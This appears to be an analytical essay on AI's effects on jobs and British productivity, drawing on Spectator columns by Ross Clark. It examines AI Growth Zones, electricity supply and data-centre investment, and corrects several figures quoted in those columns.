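A job usually consists of several tasks, and a machine that takes over one of them may leave the job in place. The Spectator Australia's piece on AI and hiring credits the investor Marc Andreessen with the point that machines replace tasks, not jobs. It explains why jobs survive using the example of Adam Smith's pin factory, where ten men shared 18 operations and made 48,000 pins a day.

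Connections between tasks can delay automation for a long time. Inventors had developed mechanical call switching by the 1880s, but AT&T began to adopt it only in the late 1910s. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2023) explain that the company took nearly a century to automate this one function because almost everything else it did was tied to the operators' work.

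Still, most of the operators' jobs eventually disappeared, and an occupation can survive while employing fewer people. If AI took over two-fifths of doctors' work and the amount of medical care stayed the same, three doctors could do what five do now. The number of doctors employed would not fall only if cheaper or faster care led people to use more of it.

### Clark's view in 2014

Clark made much the same point about doctors in his 2014 post, after reading in Wired about AI that helped diagnose difficult conditions. "It won't eliminate doctors but it might well reduce their numbers," he wrote. He thought lawyers, accountants and "certainly bankers" could follow, as technology did to white-collar work over the next century what it had already done to blue-collar work.

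In 2014 he predicted losses in particular occupations and said nothing about total employment, so that prediction is compatible with his later claim about the total. Blue-collar jobs could disappear for two centuries while total employment grew, so white-collar jobs could too. The growth in American health jobs that he cited in 2025 does not show that he was wrong about doctors, because the figure also covers nurses, carers and office staff.

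The two pieces conflict over how far to trust the comparison with the industrial revolution. Clark made the comparison himself in 2014, but in 2025 he called it "received wisdom" and used a year of employment figures to cast doubt on it. One year is a poor test of a prediction about a century. He also moved from warning professionals of "an uncomfortable time" to stressing how labour-saving machines enrich society. The 2025 piece does not mention the earlier post or explain the change.

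An unsigned Spectator leading article of February 2026, not by Clark, warns of a "white-collar wipeout", which is closer to his 2014 view. The leader writer uses the decline of British industry to alarm readers, while Clark uses history to reassure them. But the leader writer is talking about white-collar jobs and Clark about total employment, which could grow even if huge numbers of lawyers and accountants lost their jobs.

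Another writer in The Spectator contradicts Clark and thinks Britain is probably about to enter an era of mass unemployment. This writer doubts that new jobs will replace the old ones, on the grounds that AI can do almost any task faster and better than people.

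## Whether AI will raise British productivity and growth

Earlier machines eventually made Britain richer, but the newest ones have coincided with almost no growth in output per hour. *Did the iPhone kill Britain's productivity?* (The Spectator, 2023) reports that productivity grew by an average of 3.6 per cent a year from 1945 to the mid-1970s, by 2.1 per cent from then until 2006 and by 0.2 per cent from 2007 to 2019. Since 2020 it had stagnated or even fallen. The Australian reprint of the piece has no byline, so Clark may not have written it.

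Small differences in these rates add up. If output per hour had kept growing by 2.1 per cent a year after 2007, it would have been about 25 per cent higher in 2019 than it was. Prospect's *The Budget downgrade* uses the same averages for the years before and after the financial crisis, and explains that official growth forecasts depend on assumptions about productivity and limit what a chancellor can plan to spend.

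The slowdown puzzled the Spectator writer because Britain had meanwhile adopted smartphones, automated checkouts and better robots. "What is artificial intelligence about if not helping humans do their jobs more effectively?" the writer asked, then suggested that cheap migrant labour, equality law and a taste for "work-life balance" might be to blame. The piece does not test these ideas. Heys (2017), an official at the Office for National Statistics, notes in the Spectator article *The productivity puzzle* that other countries slowed down too, though less badly, so causes peculiar to Britain can explain only part of it. The iPhone is no better an explanation, since Americans have the same phones and in 2021 produced 24 per cent more per hour than the British.

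The record is a reason not to assume that a technology will raise national productivity just because it is visibly in wide use. It is not evidence that AI will fail to do so, because the figures might have been even worse without smartphones and robots.

### Sunak's engine of growth

In June 2023 Clark asked whether AI would be the new engine of growth that Rishi Sunak hoped for. The government put AI's existing value to the British economy at £3.7 billion, and shares in the chipmaker Nvidia had nearly tripled since the previous September. Clark suspected a bubble but did not think this ruled out growth from AI. People had made and lost fortunes in the dotcom bubble, and the internet still changed the economy.

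His main evidence, in the column that the American edition retitled *Is the AI hype overblown?*, was a survey by the consultancy McKinsey. Clark wrote that only 32 per cent of businesses had cut costs by adopting AI, while 63 per cent said their costs had gone up. The second figure is a mistake. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2022* (2022), 63 per cent is the average share of respondents who reported higher *revenue* from AI. The chart does not show the share whose costs rose.

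Clark also thought enthusiasm was waning because adoption fell from 58 per cent of businesses in 2019 to 50 per cent in 2022. But the figure first dropped to 50 per cent in 2020, when McKinsey changed its definition of adoption. With both points corrected, the survey's results are much less discouraging than Clark thought.

It is not good evidence for Sunak's hope either. The answers on costs and revenue describe 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and a firm's extra revenue, like its extra workers, may have been taken from a rival.

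### The case against the Action Plan

Keir Starmer's government went further than Sunak's. Its AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 called for AI Growth Zones, where data centres would get faster planning approval and grid connections. The Spectator attacked the plan that week in an article that Clark may or may not have written. According to the article, governments are bad at choosing industries because ministers favour projects that sound prestigious or create jobs in marginal constituencies, and are slow to change course in a field where most start-ups fail.

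Concorde is Clark's main example. The 1973 oil crisis ruined its commercial prospects, and only the national airlines of Britain and France ordered it, but the government had invested too much political capital to stop. A more recent example is Britishvolt, a government-backed battery venture in Northumberland that collapsed. Ministers had also promised to make Britain a green energy superpower, but China took the wind turbine and solar panel business.

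These cases show that governments can choose badly, but a list of failures alone can't show how often. Concorde is also a loose comparison, because taxpayers paid to develop that one aircraft, while private companies pay for most of the building in a growth zone. The government offers planning help, a better place in the queue for the grid and a discount on electricity. If demand for the computers falls short, investors will bear most of the loss.

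The writer was especially scornful of the official argument for putting the first zone at Culham in Oxfordshire, which was that nuclear fusion could one day power it. That is a fair criticism of the rhetoric, but O'Malley, in *What even is an 'AI growth zone', anyway?*, gives a more practical reason. Culham was the site of an experimental fusion reactor that drew enormous amounts of power, so it already has a strong grid connection. The North East zone includes the site of a former power station, and the South Wales zone a former Ford plant. O'Malley, who supports the policy, is less sure about Lanarkshire and suspects that ministers simply wanted a zone in Scotland, which is the sort of motive the Spectator writer had in mind.

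The same writer asked whether anything in the plan would bring down energy prices. The government gave a partial answer ten months later in a ministerial statement, UK Parliament's *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025), which promised cheaper electricity for data centres located where they would cut grid costs, priority for grid connections, and permission for developers to build their own high-voltage lines. Ministers said the package could bring in up to £100 billion of private investment and create more than 10,000 jobs. They wanted Britain to be "an AI maker, rather than an AI taker". But the cheaper electricity is for one favoured industry, while the Spectator writer wanted affordable energy, low taxes and simple rules for business in general.

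### What the zones have delivered

By November 2026 the government had designated five zones: Culham, the North East, North Wales, South Wales and Lanarkshire. *What are data centres and how sustainable are they?*, a briefing from the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), puts planned investment in the zones at £28.2 billion and expected jobs at 15,000.

Those are plans, and some of the numbers behind them are weak. Spotlight on Corruption's *Zoned Out*, published in October 2026, used freedom of information requests to find out where the numbers came from. EuropeanPowell, a pseudonymous blogger who advised on that research, summarises the results in *Zoned by the Applicants* (2026). The government had said the North East zone could attract up to £20 billion. Officials have since explained that this was an estimate of the extra investment needed to use all of the site's electricity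 supply, not money that anyone had committed. Ten large data centres there already had planning permission six months before the government announced the zone.

The job figures came from the developer. Ministers promised 5,000 jobs in the North East, then scaled the same estimate down to get 3,400 for Lanarkshire. Of the 1,600 direct jobs at the North East data centres, 1,200 were in construction, which leaves 400 permanent ones. *Data centres*, a House of Commons Library briefing, also gives a figure of 400 permanent jobs for the £10 billion campus at Blyth in Northumberland (Adam Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), which works out at £25 million of investment per permanent job.

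Data-centre construction across the country is also behind schedule. The government thinks Britain will need about 6 gigawatts (GW) of capacity by 2030, three times what it has. Koopman (2026), in *Healey’s grid pledge faces test as data centre pipeline stalls*, reports a Science Works analysis that found only 13 per cent of planned capacity was under construction. More than two-fifths had no announced tenant. Alexander (2026), in *Inside the reality of Britain’s data centre boom*, reports that the only announced tenant in Lanarkshire is CoreWeave, an American company that would be very vulnerable if investors lost faith in AI. Alexander also found that much of Britain's existing capacity is unused.

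Neither Spectator column on the Action Plan considers that customers, as well as power, might be scarce. Large data centres take years to build, so it is too early to call the zones a failure, but the case for their success still rests mostly on announcements.

The growth minister said in November that data centre construction would continue because the centres are "essential infrastructure" (Chen, 2026, *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction*). John Healey, the chancellor, is more guarded. He told Jarvis (2026, *John Healey says "we have to develop more data centres"*) that he would back them if they benefit local communities, and he warned against a free-for-all.

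### Electricity for AI

In a February 2026 Spectator column, Clark argued that the AI industry Starmer wanted faced a more basic obstacle, Britain's shrinking electricity supply. British power stations were producing only three-quarters as much electricity as in 2000. Output from coal, gas and nuclear stations had fallen by two gigawatt-hours for every one added by wind and solar. Britain imported 43.7 terawatt-hours in 2024, about a seventh of its supply.

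These figures are less alarming than they look. Power stations produce what customers want to buy, and Clark says industry was using 28 per cent less electricity than in 2000 and households 16 per cent less, so lower output does not necessarily mean lower capacity. He also says imports were four times exports, which means net imports were about 33 TWh, or 11 per cent of consumption. His worry about reliability is better founded, because data centres need power day and night and many of the stations that have closed could run on a windless evening.

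In the column, Clark overstates the power demand of Stargate, a $500 billion American project, relative to Britain's. He writes that its ten data centres could consume up to 50 GW, "nearly twice Britain's average energy consumption last year". He must mean electricity, since total energy use is much higher. But he gives Britain's annual consumption as 290 TWh, an average of 33 GW over the year's 8,760 hours, so 50 GW is about one and a half times as much.

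The 50 GW figure also looks far too high. In September 2025 OpenAI, which leads the project, put the full $500 billion commitment at 10 GW, less than a third of Britain's average consumption. Stargate is a private venture that Donald Trump announced at the White House. Clark wrongly describes it as a project of Trump's administration.

Clark also complains that the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which plans Britain's electricity supply, does not "even mention AI" in its forecasts to 2050. NESO counts AI's demand under data centres, so Clark was wrong to suggest that its planners had overlooked the industry, although they may have underestimated it. In written evidence to Parliament, NESO says its 2025 scenarios include between 3.7 and 6.3 GW of data centres in 2030, with a central forecast of 5.2 GW using just over 20 TWh a year. BeBeez's *UK grid operator high uncertainty on data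 center growth makes forecasting hard* quotes the forecast to 2050, in which data centres' annual use rises from 7.6 TWh today to between 30 and 71 TWh. NESO confirmed in reply to an information request that the research behind these 2025 scenarios also informed the Action Plan.

The growth in NESO's central forecast would add about 12 TWh to electricity demand by 2030, some 4 per cent of what Britain uses now. The fourfold rise forecast in the Commons Library briefing would add about 22 TWh, or 8 per cent. NESO's *Bold and sustained action on clean energy “imperative” now and beyond 2030* puts total demand at up to 785 TWh by 2050. Clark himself attributes most of the growth in NESO's forecasts to electric transport and heating. On these numbers, AI makes it harder to meet demand but is not the main source of the growth.

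### Grid connections and prices

Clark's conclusion that electricity is holding back British AI is stronger than his argument for it. The main constraint at present is the wait for a grid connection. *Britain's data centre boom is a queue* (Anthony, GridteamAI, 2026) cites figures from the energy regulator, Ofgem, showing that developers have requested 73 GW for about 315 data-centre projects, while about 2 GW is connected. The requests total more than twice the country's average electricity consumption, so developers will probably never build much of that capacity. But speculative applications can still delay serious ones.

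One serious project has already lost its main customer, Microsoft. The British start-up Nscale was building the £2 billion data centre at Loughton in Essex, outside the growth zones. Slashdot's *Planned UK Data Center Delayed Until 2030s Over Power Grid Delays* (2026) relays that the site could not get the electricity to switch on, and Microsoft pulled out. In the October Budget, Healey offered important projects quicker grid connections if they met conditions on jobs and the environment. A few will be able to run their own gas turbines while they wait.

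The price of power is the other limit. Adam Clark and colleagues cite a Social Market Foundation finding that powering a data centre costs four times as much in Britain as in the United States. The think tank's *How to power AI* (2025) warned that operators would go to other countries if Britain could not supply affordable low-carbon power. This warning is close to Ross Clark's view, and it does not depend on his figures for generation or Stargate.

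### Evidence that AI raises productivity

Studies of single tasks have found large gains. In 2023 the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 professionals short writing tasks and let half of them use ChatGPT. Those who could use it took 40 per cent less time, and graders rated their work higher. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer support agents at one company and found that agents resolved about 15 per cent more problems an hour once they had an AI assistant. The newest and least skilled agents gained most.

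The gains are smaller in studies of whole jobs. In the Danish survey described earlier, AI chatbot users saved an average of about 3 per cent of their working time. An example shows how both results can be true. Suppose AI cuts the time for certain tasks by 30 per cent, those tasks take up a fifth of the working week, and half of all workers use it for them. The saving across the workforce is 30 per cent of a fifth of a half, or 3 per cent. Spread over ten years, that would add about 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Britain's rate would rise from 0.2 to 0.5 per cent, still far below the 2.1 per cent of the years before 2007.

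That arithmetic depends on what AI can do. All three studies used much weaker systems than those of late 2026, and software that completes a day's work unaided could affect far more of the week. But time saved on one task doesn't always produce more output, because the work may then wait for somebody to check or approve it.

National statistics do not yet show whether AI is raising productivity. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the American economist Jason Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI in the US "debatable and not large". The downward revision to American payrolls supports the optimists' case a little, because the same output from fewer workers means higher productivity, but AI may not be the cause. In Britain, estimates of hours worked depend on the household survey, and the Office for National Statistics has warned about that survey's short-term movements,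 so a modest gain from AI could go unnoticed for some time.

Furman also estimated that the data-centre boom had so far added about 0.3 per cent to American GDP, or about 0.6 per cent including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices. This is small for one of the largest peacetime investment booms in US history, because most of the money goes on imports. Britain would have to import most of the equipment too.

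### Using AI without hosting it

A country can gain from AI without hosting the computers that run it. Suppose a law firm in Leeds pays £1 million a year for an AI service that runs in Texas, and the service saves it £3 million of work. The £1 million is an import, but the other £2 million stays in Leeds as profit, higher pay or lower fees. If the computers were in Lanarkshire instead, Britain would also collect some of the £1 million through wages, electricity sales and business rates. It would collect only some because, as Alexander found, American companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate the pipeline of data centres to be built in Britain.

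Britain could easily gain more from using AI than from expanding its data centres. The Commons Library briefing cites an estimate by the trade body techUK that data centres contribute £4.7 billion a year to the British economy. If that contribution grew in proportion to capacity, going from 2 to 6 GW would add about £9 billion a year, or 0.3 per cent of an economy of roughly £3 trillion. A 1 per cent rise in productivity across the economy would be worth about £30 billion a year. The techUK estimate is rough, because it averages studies from other countries, but the difference between £9 billion and £30 billion is large.

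Britain still has reasons to keep some computing capacity in the country. O'Malley points out that sending sensitive material such as health records abroad can be unwise for legal and security reasons. A foreign supplier might also serve its own country first in a shortage. These are arguments for having enough capacity for essential uses, a much smaller aim than becoming an AI superpower. Hosting data centres also has drawbacks for everyone else on the grid. Data centres use 20 per cent of Ireland's electricity, according to Electric Insights' *AI and data centres push up Britain’s electricity demand*, and the Irish government stopped new ones for three years to protect consumers.

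Clark's point about expensive electricity is a good reason to doubt that Britain will become a major host of AI data centres, but it has little bearing on whether AI will raise British productivity, because a firm in Leeds does not pay British electricity prices for computing done in Texas. Whether British employers use AI well matters more, and the 2023 Spectator column on productivity offers a clue. American-owned companies operating in Britain are apparently 20 per cent more productive than British-owned ones. Some of that gap may reflect the industries they choose, but electricity prices are unlikely to explain it, because both groups buy their power in Britain.
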